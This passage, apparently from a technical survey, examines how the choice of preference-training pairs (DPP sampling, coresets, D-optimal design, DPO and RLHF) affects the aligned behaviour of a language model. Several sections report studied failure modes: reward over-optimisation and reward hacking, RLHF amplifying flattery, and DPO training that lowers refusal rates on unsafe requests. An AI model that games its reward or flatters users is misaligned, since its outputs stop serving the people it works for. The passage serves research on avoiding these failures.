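For other losses, the guarantees require weights, because a DPP draws unusual items more often than their share of the pool. Suppose a pool contains two near-duplicates, a and b, with similarity 0.9, and an unrelated item c. A k-DPP that draws two items includes c 91 percent of the time, and a and b 54 percent of the time each. On average, c makes up 46 percent of the sample, though it is a third of the pool. Weighting each drawn item by the inverse of its inclusion probability, which gives 1.10 for c and 1.84 for a and b, makes the sample's loss equal the pool's loss on average. Without the weights, rare items have too much influence on training, whether they are dangerous requests or formatting errors.

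Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard (2018), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets*, proved that a large enough weighted DPP sample is probably a strong coreset, so it approximates the pool's loss at every parameter setting. The inclusion probabilities should be proportional to the sensitivities, and the sample size must be at least

(32 𝔖² / ε²) × log(4η/δ)

Here 𝔖 is the total sensitivity, δ is the accepted risk of failure, and η is at least 1 and typically grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For a linear reward model with margins of at most 1, 𝔖 can reach 4.2. With 𝔖 = 4.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 247,000 pairs, nearly all of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, even if η is only 1.

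Tremblay and colleagues call their result "in a sense disappointing" because it is no better than the one for independent sampling. The proof uses only each item's chance of inclusion, not the tendency of similar items to exclude each other. The sensitivities are also impractical to compute. Even for linear regression, computing them takes longer than fitting the model to the whole pool. In their experiments, Tremblay and colleagues used heuristics instead, which beat independent sampling on clustering and regression.

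Compared with including each item independently with the same probabilities, a DPP provably never increases the variance of the weighted loss. The proof requires values that are never negative, which is true of losses but not of gradients. In the pool of two items with similarity 0.9, if each item has a gradient of 1, the variance of the weighted sum is 2.2 under the DPP and 3.4 under independent inclusion. Suppose the second item's label is reversed, so its gradient becomes −1, but the similarity stays at 0.9, as it would if it were computed from the prompts alone. The variance then rises to 4.5 under the DPP but stays at 3.4 under independent inclusion. The DPP rarely draws both items, so their gradients rarely cancel. For one class of DPPs with a fixed sample size, Tremblay and colleagues proved a reduction that holds for either sign, but only compared with independent draws that can pick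 the same item twice.

It took until 2024 to show that a DPP can produce provably smaller coresets than independent sampling. Earlier work had found that for one specially constructed DPP, the variance falls in proportion to m^−(1 + 1/d), where m is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. With independent sampling it falls in proportion to 1/m. Bardenet, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Small coresets via negative dependence*, proved that this advantage carries over to coresets, whose error must be small at all parameter settings at once. Ignoring constants, the rates imply the following:

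| Dimensions | Independent draws that match 10,000 DPP draws |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 25,100 |
| 100 | 10,960 |
| 4,096 | 10,020 |

At the size of a language model's last layer, the advantage is 0.2 percent. Bardenet and colleagues saw the same trend when they clustered images of handwritten digits. When they compressed the images to four dimensions, the error fell faster with DPPs than with independent sampling, but this advantage gradually disappeared as they kept more dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the data are independent draws from a density that the developer can estimate well, which is hard in high dimensions.

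Bardenet and colleagues suggest compressing the data before applying the method. This could work for preference data if a few dimensions capture most of what affects the loss. A developer would have to check that compression doesn't discard information that matters, such as whether a response contains the word "not".

### D-optimal design

Maximising the determinant is a form of optimal design. Dereziński and colleagues note that optimal design is appropriate when the labels follow a statistical model, whereas volume sampling guards against the worst case. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, r = w·h, is such a model, so the aim is to choose the comparisons that best determine w.

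Each comparison adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information about w, where z is the difference vector and p is the probability that the first response wins. If the responses in each pair are about equally good, p(1 − p) is always close to ¼, so we can work with V, the sum of zzᵀ over the chosen pairs. The plausible values of w form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det V. A D-optimal design maximises det V, which minimises this volume.

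Suppose a budget of 100 comparisons must cover two independent directions, such as accuracy and caution. Each comparison tests one direction, with a difference vector of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the standard error in each direction is proportional to one over the square root of its number of comparisons. With 90 comparisons for accuracy and 10 for caution, the standard errors are proportional to 0.105 and 0.316, and det V is 900. With 50 for each, both are proportional to 0.141, and det V is 2,500. If 90 percent of the pool tests accuracy, random selection gives roughly the 90/10 split, while D-optimal design gives the even one. If the pool is already balanced, random selection also gives a roughly even split, so D-optimal design has no real advantage.

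A DPP never draws two identical items, because any set containing both has determinant zero, whereas an optimal design may repeat a comparison to make the estimate more precise. The two are still closely connected. If L contains the inner products of the difference vectors, then det(I + L_S) = det(I + V), so the monotone log-determinant from the discussion of greedy selection is also a slightly regularised version of D-optimality.

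*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends a classic theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz from single measurements to lists of responses. For pairs, the prediction variance zᵀV⁻¹z measures uncertainty about the reward difference between two responses. By the theorem, the mix of comparisons that maximises det V also minimises the largest prediction variance in the pool, and this minimum is d/n for n comparisons. In the example, the balanced design gives a variance of 2/100 = 0.02 for both directions, while the 90–10 split gives 0.011 for accuracy and 0.1 for caution.

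An optimal design need not produce a dataset that most people would call diverse. There is an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that is 55 pairs, so a developer with a budget of 10,000 labels could ask about each pair some 180 times.

The paper illustrates the advantage over uniform sampling with a pool of L lists in which only one list provides information about a certain feature. With 10,000 lists and 1,000 queries, uniform sampling would probably never select that list, while the optimal design would assign half the queries to it. The paper's bound on the largest squared prediction error is on the order of d²/n for the optimal design, and the same proof gives dL/n for uniform sampling. But the optimal design leaves only 500 queries for the other 9,999 lists, which doubles the variance of their predictions.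 This may be worthwhile if the rare list matters enough, for example because it is about a dangerous request.

The d² factor in the bound is a problem for language models. Ignoring constants, the bound drops below 1 only after about 17 million comparisons with 4,096 features, while 10,000 comparisons bring it down to 0.01 with ten features.

### From parameter error to the policy

An accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, connect the two. They assume a linear reward in known features, one true parameter vector w\*, and Bradley–Terry labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ satisfies

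√( (ŵ − w\*)ᵀ (V/n) (ŵ − w\*) ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. But V is zero in any direction that no training pair covers, and the error there can be as large as the assumptions allow.

A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can therefore fail. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which its expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible for every sample size above one. Such failures can occur when a response is rarely compared. Suppose response B is worse than response A by a reward of 1, and annotators compare the two only once. B wins that comparison 27 percent of the time, and the policy then chooses B if no other data inform the estimate of its reward. The expected shortfall is 0.27, however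 many times annotators compare A with other responses.

Zhu and colleagues fix this with pessimism, which discounts responses that the data cover poorly. Let u(π) be the average features of policy π's responses minus those of the reference policy. The true advantage of π over the reference policy is then w\*·u(π), and a simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Build a confidence region around ŵ that very probably contains w\*. It is narrow in directions with many comparisons and wide in the others.
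2. Score each policy by the smallest value of w·u(π) for any w in the region, and choose the policy with the highest score.
3. The chosen policy's true advantage is at least its score, because w\* is in the region. Its score is at least that of the best policy, π\*.
4. The score of π\* is below its true advantage by at most the width of the region in the direction u(π\*).

The shortfall in reward is therefore at most

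2C √(d + log(1/δ)) × √( u(π\*)ᵀ V⁻¹ u(π\*) )

The choice of pairs affects only the last factor, the uncertainty in the direction from the reference policy to the best one. The data can cover other directions poorly without affecting the bound.

In the two-direction example, if the best policy differs from the reference policy only in accuracy, the last factor is 0.105 with the 90–10 split and 0.141 with the balanced one, so balancing makes the bound a third worse. If the best policy differs only in caution, the factors are 0.316 and 0.141, so balancing makes the bound more than twice as good. With no comparisons for caution, there is no bound. A developer who doesn't know which direction matters therefore has good reason to balance the comparisons. This is the best argument for diversity in preference training because it links the choice of pairs to the reward of the final policy, without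 requiring that the subset resemble the pool.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers can implement pessimism by adding regularisation to policy training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. However, the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model is only a rough substitute for pessimism, because it depends on how far the policy moves, regardless of how many comparisons support the move.

### Non-linear rewards

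Language models aren't linear in fixed features. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the difference vector with φ, the gradient of the DPO margin. They show that, for a very wide network,

| learned reward difference − true reward difference | ≤ ν √( φᵀ V⁻¹ φ ) + e

where V is now a regularised sum of φφᵀ over the pairs labelled so far, and ν and e don't depend on the pair. ActiveDPO repeatedly selects the pair with the largest φᵀV⁻¹φ and adds its φφᵀ to V. Since each addition multiplies det V by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ, this is the greedy algorithm for D-optimal design, applied to gradients. Like other D-optimal designs, it doesn't need the label of the pair it selects.

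The proof is for a fully connected network with Bradley–Terry labels and a bounded true reward. It relies on the fact that a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training, so its gradients barely change. The required width is extreme because the error e includes the factor L^(9/2)/m^(1/6), where L is the number of layers and m is their width. For 32 layers, the numerator is about 5.9 million, and m would have to be about 4 × 10⁴⁰ for the denominator to match it. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the experiments, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof is missing a step for transformers, the architecture that language models use.

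The practical algorithm differs from the theory in other ways too, so ActiveDPO is best understood as a heuristic inspired by a theorem. It computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters, compresses them to 8,192 dimensions by random projection, and scales them all to the same norm. Without the scaling, response length affects the selection, although the paper describes the bias as favouring short responses in one passage and long ones in another. Wang and colleagues found in early tests on instruction data that selecting for diverse gradients favoured short responses. The scaling improved results on one dataset and made little difference on another.

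An experiment in the same paper supports the idea that selection should depend on the model being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of instructions, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. An embedding from a separate network would represent the data identically for both versions, so it couldn't be used to predict this difference.

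### When the features are wrong

The bounds for linear rewards assume that the developer knows the right features. Zhu and colleagues note that these usually come from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, and that developers often train the earlier layers too. More data won't make up for a missing feature. In the earlier example with requests to kill a frozen process and to kill a neighbour, the difference vectors were (1, 0) and (−1, −1), where the second feature recorded whether a response answered a dangerous request. Without that feature, they are 1 and −1. Both have zzᵀ = 1, so an optimal design treats the two comparisons as interchangeable and might include only one.

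Similarly, the embedding determines which texts a DPP treats as different. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, a small and a larger embedding model gave very similar results for open-ended writing. For mathematics, the larger one better distinguished solutions with different structures, but neither was good at separating correct from incorrect reasoning. The DPP made the sets of solutions more varied, but the chance that a set contained a correct answer stayed about the same. If preference labels depend on correctness, diversity in such an embedding may add little information about what the annotators want.

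An optimal design is also bad at revealing that its features are wrong. If length is the only feature, det V is largest when every comparison uses the pair with the greatest difference in length. Suppose people like longer answers up to about 300 words and dislike them beyond that. Comparing only 20-word answers with 3,000-word ones would never reveal the preference for 300. A random sample would include some intermediate lengths, which could show that a linear model fits poorly.

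### When the labels don't follow the model

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that they press the wrong button 10 percent of the time. For a true margin of 2, the preferred response wins 80 percent of comparisons instead of 88 percent. Fitting a model that ignores these mistakes gives an estimated margin of 1.42. For a true margin of 5, the estimate is 2.14. The larger margin shrinks more, so the error depends on which pairs the developer selects.

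Suppose the true reward is the sum of two features, so w\* = (1, 1), and the pool contains the difference vectors (5, 0) and (0, 2). With unlimited labels, the estimate converges to (0.43, 0.71). If one response is better than another by 1.2 on the first feature and worse by 1 on the second, its true advantage is 0.2, but its estimated advantage is −0.19, so the model ranks it lower. More labels only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate. D-optimal design can make the problem worse because it favours long difference vectors, which often have the largest margins.

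Even without mistakes, comparisons with large margins provide less information than V suggests. At a margin of 5, p(1 − p) is 0.0066, so about 38 such comparisons provide as much information as one with an equally long difference vector and a margin of 0. A developer could include this factor in the design, but calculating it requires knowing w, which the labels are collected to estimate. One solution is to label in rounds and use each round's estimate to plan the next.

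The theory also assumes that all annotators share one reward. If they don't, the estimate converges to a compromise that may match nobody's preferences. The ActiveDPO experiments couldn't test this because a reward model rather than people labelled the new responses. The same kind of reward model also scored the results.

### When the selection uses the labels

The standard errors in an optimal design assume the developer chooses each pair without seeing its label. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* fixes the whole design in advance. ActiveDPO uses earlier labels to choose later pairs, which its theory allows.

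Pruning methods such as DOG-DPO start from labelled pairs, so they could violate this assumption. Suppose 100 near-identical comparisons split 73 to 27, which implies a margin of about 1. If a developer keeps only the pairs that the current model orders correctly, the split becomes 73 to 0, and the estimated margin grows without limit. Selection by det V avoids this because reversing a label doesn't change zzᵀ.

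A determinant built from distances doesn't have this property. With the similarity exp(−γd²), reversing a label moves a pair from z to −z, which can be far away. Two pairs with the same label then look like duplicates, while two with opposite labels look very different. A diverse subset of two from the 100 comparisons would almost certainly contain one of each label. A model trained on them without weights would learn a margin of 0 and lose the majority's preference. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its inclusion probability would restore the 73–27 split on average, but greedy selection doesn't provide these probabilities.

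## From a low preference loss to aligned behaviour

Suppose a selection method succeeds, and the model trained on the subset has nearly the same loss on the pool as a model trained on every pair. To conclude that this model will behave well, a developer needs three further premises:

- A low loss on the pool means a low loss on the responses that the trained model will produce.
- A low loss on those responses means good behaviour.
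- The pool's labels express the behaviour that the developer wants.

Zhu and colleagues' policy bound applies to the final reward without these steps, but only because it assumes known features, a linear reward and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Fifty dangerous pairs in ten thousand

Even "nearly the same loss" leaves room for a serious failure, because the loss is an average. Take a pool of 10,000 pairs, 50 of which concern one dangerous request. The full-data model has a loss of 0.1 on every pair. The subset model matches it on 9,950 pairs but has a loss of 3 on the other 50, so its average is

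(9,950 × 0.1 + 50 × 3) / 10,000 = 0.1145

That is only 0.0145 higher, an increase of 14.5 percent. It is allowed by any guarantee with a 15 percent tolerance, such as a strong coreset with ε = 0.07. But a loss of 0.1 means the model gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent, and a loss of 3 means 5 percent. On the dangerous request, the subset model gives a probability of 95 percent that the wrong response is the better one.

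A stricter tolerance helps, but only partly. At 1 percent, the average loss can rise by 0.001, or 10 in total over the pool. If the 50 pairs share that increase equally, each has a loss of 0.3, and the model still favours the right response with a probability of 74 percent. But if only three pairs share it, each can have a loss above 3.

Supporters of coverage methods can reply that these methods are good at preventing this failure. A random subset of 100 pairs misses all 50 dangerous ones 60 percent of the time. K-center selection must include at least one of them if all 50 lie farther from the rest of the pool than the covering radius. Since the 50 pairs concern the same request, a model trained on one or two of them may well handle the others correctly.

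This reply works only if the embedding separates the 50 pairs from harmless ones with similar wording, which embeddings often fail to do. A developer who knows about the dangerous request can measure the loss on those pairs separately, but that isn't possible for a danger nobody has thought of.

### Responses outside the pool

Machine-learning models usually do about as well on new examples as on held-out ones from the same source, so a low loss on a large pool is decent evidence that the loss will be low on similar pairs. However, the pool's responses came from earlier models, and preference training may lead the trained model to give responses that those models rarely gave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in a reward model's accuracy a reward-model generalization gap.

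Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that a small error can survive this change if the reference model covers every policy well enough. Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. (For DPO, the learned reward is the one that the policy's probabilities imply.) Let C be the largest factor by which any policy could make any response more probable than it is under the reference model. The proof has four steps:

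1. The trained policy is the best one for the learned reward. It can fall short of the truly best policy only if the learned reward misjudges the difference between a response from one policy and a response from the other.
2. The average misjudgement is at most the root-mean-square misjudgement.
3. Neither policy makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. Since each difference involves two responses, the mean squared misjudgement is at most C² times what it is on the reference model's responses.
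4. The shortfall in reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, is therefore at most on the order of C√ε.

With ε = 0.0001 and C = 10, the limit is around 0.1. But for language models, C is far larger. If a prompt has N possible responses, the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less. Some policy gives that response every time, so C is at least N. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token responses.

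Without this coverage, DPO can fail completely. Song and colleagues describe a case with three possible responses, of which the reference model only ever gives two. DPO learns rewards for those two that are slightly too low, so their probabilities add up to less than one and the remainder goes to the third response. Because the reference model never gives that response, the drift penalty is infinite, which makes the policy's value minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite, but it could still be very large.

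RLHF with a separate reward model needs less coverage. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the reference model is at most 2R/β, so the reference model only has to cover policies within that bound. Even for these policies, the factor can be exponentially large.

According to the coverage theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), if a high-reward response to a prompt never appears in the data, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves that response's probability unchanged. If the pool lacked the best response, DPO would have no way to promote it, however low the loss became.

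As worded, the theorem can't hold for language models in general, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. Suppose the preferred response, the rejected response and an unseen one start at 60, 20 and 20 percent. Training multiplies the weight of the preferred response by e and divides that of the rejected response by e. After rescaling, the unseen response falls to 10.5 percent, although it appears in no training pair. In a neural network, responses also share parameters, which causes further side effects. The practical lesson still holds, because the data contains no direct evidence about the unseen response.

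The experiments in the same paper suggest that good preferred responses matter more than a wide range of rejected ones. Pan and colleagues sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality levels by reward-model score. When the rejected responses were the worst ones, raising the preferred responses from low to best quality increased the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When the preferred responses were the best ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent as the quality of the rejected responses changed. Selecting pairs by a diversity score that ignores quality could therefore discard the most useful ones.

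A fixed pool may be enough, because a model can judge a response correctly without having seen it. If the reward is linear in known features, the pairs only have to cover the directions in feature space, which is what D-optimal design aims for. In a variant of an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compares only the first two. The features change by (−½, ½) from the first response to the second, and by the same amount from the second to the third. A linear model that learns that the second response scores 4.5 higher than the first therefore predicts that the third scores 4.5 higher than the second. If all three start out equally likely and β = 1, the ideal policy gives the unseen third response 99 percent of the time.

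Song and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the data compared only 50 of the responses. DPO made the best response more likely even though it was not among those 50. When they repeated the simulation without shared features, DPO moved probability to unseen responses that could be arbitrarily bad. Extrapolation therefore depends on how well the features track what people prefer. If the third response in the example were simply longer, and people disliked answers of that length, the same inference would be wrong.

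Another solution is to generate responses with the updated model, label them, and train again. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds that this approach converges quickly if each batch exceeds a size that depends on coverage. This deals well with the problem of changing responses, but it requires new labelled responses each round instead of a single subset chosen from a fixed pool.

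### How the loss can fall while the answers get worse

If the pairs come from the model itself, there is good theoretical reason to expect a low loss to lead to good behaviour. With Bradley–Terry labels and enough data, minimising the DPO loss gives the policy that best trades off reward against drift from the reference model.

In practice, training stops short of that ideal policy, and the DPO loss depends only on the margin between two responses. For example, suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request with either of two refusals or with a harmful answer, and the label favours the first refusal over the second:

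| | First refusal | Second refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 |
| After training | 20% | 0.01% | 79.99% | 0.39 |

The loss has fallen by almost half, but the model now complies four times out of five. A pair containing the first refusal and the harmful answer would have revealed the problem, because its loss would have risen from 0.69 to 0.85.

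In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely on average. They produced it by training a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85 percent to as low as 1 percent, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

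They then trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT, even though refusal was the only goal of the training and the responses came from the models themselves. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, as in the table.

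The explanation has to do with how similar the two responses are. DPO moves the model along the difference between them, and whatever they share cancels out. If both are refusals, the remaining difference may have little to do with refusing. Razin and colleagues use a simplified model of training to derive a score that predicts how strongly a pair will cause displacement:

CHES = h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal feature vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, respectively. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred responses. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted these drops.

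If we write the difference vector as z = h⁺ − h⁻, the score equals −h⁺·z, so it depends on which response the label favours. For h⁺ = (3, 5) and h⁻ = (4, 6), the score is 8. If we swap the two responses, it is −10, which predicts much less displacement. A D-optimal design does not use the label, so it ranks the two pairs as equally useful.

Displacement isn't always harmful. In the example with three rewards, a good policy should make both responses in the data less likely, because a better response exists. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement can do more damage in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct.

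Developers can also change the loss. When Razin and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for giving the preferred response, refusals no longer fell. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) develops other losses for the same purpose. These remedies weaken the objection to preference training, but the need for them confirms that a low DPO loss isn't enough by itself.

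### When a reward model is nearly right

RLHF has a similar problem, because a reward model that does well on test pairs can still lead to a poor policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 when it was trained with reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

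One reason is that some errors matter more than others. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that different pairs contribute different gradients, so it matters where a reward model is wrong as well as how often. Wen and colleagues found that, with reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the policy's quality better when the preferred responses in the test pairs ranked near the top. They also cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and co-authors subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret", where regret is the shortfall from the best policy.

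Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, training is slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely responses. Their lower limit on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −⅓, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit ten times longer. The loss is a better guide than accuracy here. A reward model that orders every pair correctly, but by a score difference of only 0.01, has an accuracy of 100 percent and a loss of 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss.

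*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a simple example of how a mostly accurate reward can cause harm. A model can give three responses with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and initially gives them 49, 49 and 2 percent of the time. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant score. Suppose this score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward. But that response is rare, and the correlation between learned reward and quality over the initial model's responses is 0.82. The outcome depends on the strength β of the drift penalty:

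| | Share of the worst response | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training raises both the learned reward and response quality, but with stronger training the learned reward keeps rising while quality collapses. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it occurs in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that choose among several sampled responses.

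*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a condition under which quality is certain to improve. Let ρ be the correlation between learned reward and quality on the reference model's responses, and measure all gains in standard deviations over those responses. For a single prompt,

true gain ≥ ( learned gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² ) / ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The part of the learned reward that is unrelated to quality can mislead the policy only as far as the policy moves. In the example, the bound guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.058 for β = 0.1, and the actual rise is 0.075. For β = 0.02, it allows a fall of up to 0.30, and the actual fall is 0.27.

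The gap between learned reward and quality therefore closes if the correlation is nearly perfect or if the policy stays close to the reference model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a penalty based on this bound, with a strength proportional to √(1 − ρ²). To set that strength, a developer has to know or estimate the correlation between learned reward and true quality, and can't infer it from the loss on the pool if the labels are wrong.

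### Labels that reward the wrong thing

Preference labels are attractive because people can often recognise a better answer without being able to state a rule for it. A larger pool also tends to reduce the effect of random labelling mistakes, but not of systematic ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper about writing style in research papers, lists features that raters reward, including length, bulleted lists, bold text and agreement with the user's views. In an experiment in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy then apologised more and more until training collapsed.

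Over-optimisation can occur when a reward model has too little data, so it doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. In a simulation reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large reward model to produce both the labels and the true score, which made the labels right by definition. They trained small reward models on 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. They then collected labels on the new policy's responses, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. This reduced over-optimisation, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

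The simulation also showed that keeping all the data from earlier rounds worked better than drawing a random subset of constant size. Requiring the subset to contain every prompt exactly once, which maximises prompt coverage, helped only slightly. Wolf and colleagues didn't test selection by embeddings, but their result is a reason to doubt that covering the prompts can replace more comparisons.

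More rounds can correct a reward model's errors in predicting the labels, but not errors in the labels themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of flattery and agreement increase after RLHF, possibly because annotators prefer them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because the fault lies in the comparisons themselves. That seems too strong, since better-informed annotators might penalise flattery. But it is right about a fixed pool of comparisons. If the labels in the pool favour flattery, fitting them perfectly produces a model that flatters.

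A flawed reward need not make a model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response, which leaves their order unchanged. The harm depends on whether the errors favour responses that training can easily make more common. If they do, the model can start to get worse early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the reward used in training rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

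The number of wrong labels is hard to estimate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automated method to flag 450 suspicious pairs among the 8,552 in the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. One language model classified 191 of the flagged labels as errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Errors may be less common where quality is easier to check. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in several datasets with a reward model's scores and found fewer inconsistencies in a set of programming pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

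### Copying the pool or improving on it

A perfect coreset preserves all of a pool's faults, from mislabelled pairs to a preference for flattery and pairs that cause displacement.

The refusal experiment shows how much this can matter. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates rose above their starting level, and subsets of up to 15 percent gave similar results. With larger subsets, refusals fell, as they had with all the data. A subset that reproduced the full-data model would also have reproduced its drop in refusals. The 5 percent subset worked because it was unrepresentative, with a larger share of pairs in which only one response was a refusal.

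Gao and colleagues likewise got a better model by dropping the harder half of UltraFeedback. In both cases, the researchers chose pairs for their effect on training and did not try to cover the pool. Under a coreset guarantee, any such improvement would count as an error, because if the full-data model has the lowest possible loss on the pool, a better-behaved model cannot have a lower one.

A developer can also improve on a pool without dropping pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement, are worth keeping if the developer trains on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, builds on curriculum learning, which presents examples in a planned order, and it outperformed two methods that only change the loss. Whether a pair is harmful may depend on the training method, so a developer can't always identify the bad pairs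 from the data alone. Testing the trained model's behaviour, such as its refusal rate on new dangerous requests, can show whether leaving pairs out helped.

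## How selection changes which preferences are learned

Dropping pairs can improve a model, but it also changes the balance of opinion in the data. When annotators disagree, or when no single reward function fits all their choices, the learned reward depends on how often each comparison appears and how often each response is preferred. These frequencies differ between a subset chosen for diversity and the pool it came from. Unless the pairs are weighted to restore the pool's frequencies, training leads to a different reward, and collecting more data in the same way won't correct it.

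### Ninety short answers and ten long ones

Suppose a pool contains 100 near-identical pairs, each with a short and a long answer to the same question. The answers have the same features apart from length. Annotators preferred the short one in 90 pairs and the long one in 10. If s is the reward of the short answer minus that of the long one, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−90 log σ(s) − 10 log σ(−s)

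This loss is lowest when σ(s) = 0.9, so s = ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference vectors take only two values, 1 and −1, so a diverse subset of two has one of each, as in the earlier example with a 73–27 split. The loss on that subset is lowest at s = 0.

| Training data | Fitted s | Implied preference for the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs | 2.2 | 90% |
| One pair of each kind | 0 | 50% |
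| One of each kind, weighted 90 and 10 | 2.2 | 90% |

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the ideal policy gives the short answer 90 percent of the time in the first and third cases, and 50 percent in the second. The third row shows the weights a coreset would use.

Selection by prompt embeddings treats all 100 pairs as one item, so the developer keeps a single pair. That pair has a 90 percent chance of favouring the short answer, and s then grows without limit in the direction of the pair's preference. A random subset preserves the 90–10 split on average, but ten pairs drawn at random from the 100 have a 33 percent chance of including no vote for the long answer.

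The same numbers can arise without any disagreement. Suppose 90 pairs come from questions where everyone wants a short answer and 10 from questions where everyone wants a long one, and length is the reward model's only feature. The fit is again s = 2.2, which is wrong for all ten pairs where people want a long answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem showing that this can happen even within a single prompt. For some features and populations, a linear reward ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers, because other comparisons dominate the fit. In the length example, keeping one pair of each kind would give s = 0, which is wrong for both kinds of question, so the model needs a feature that tells them apart.

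### What repetition means

Whether 2.2 or 0 is the better answer depends on where the 100 pairs came from. If a developer asked 100 people chosen at random, the 90–10 split is a poll result, and keeping one vote from each side would replace it with a tie.

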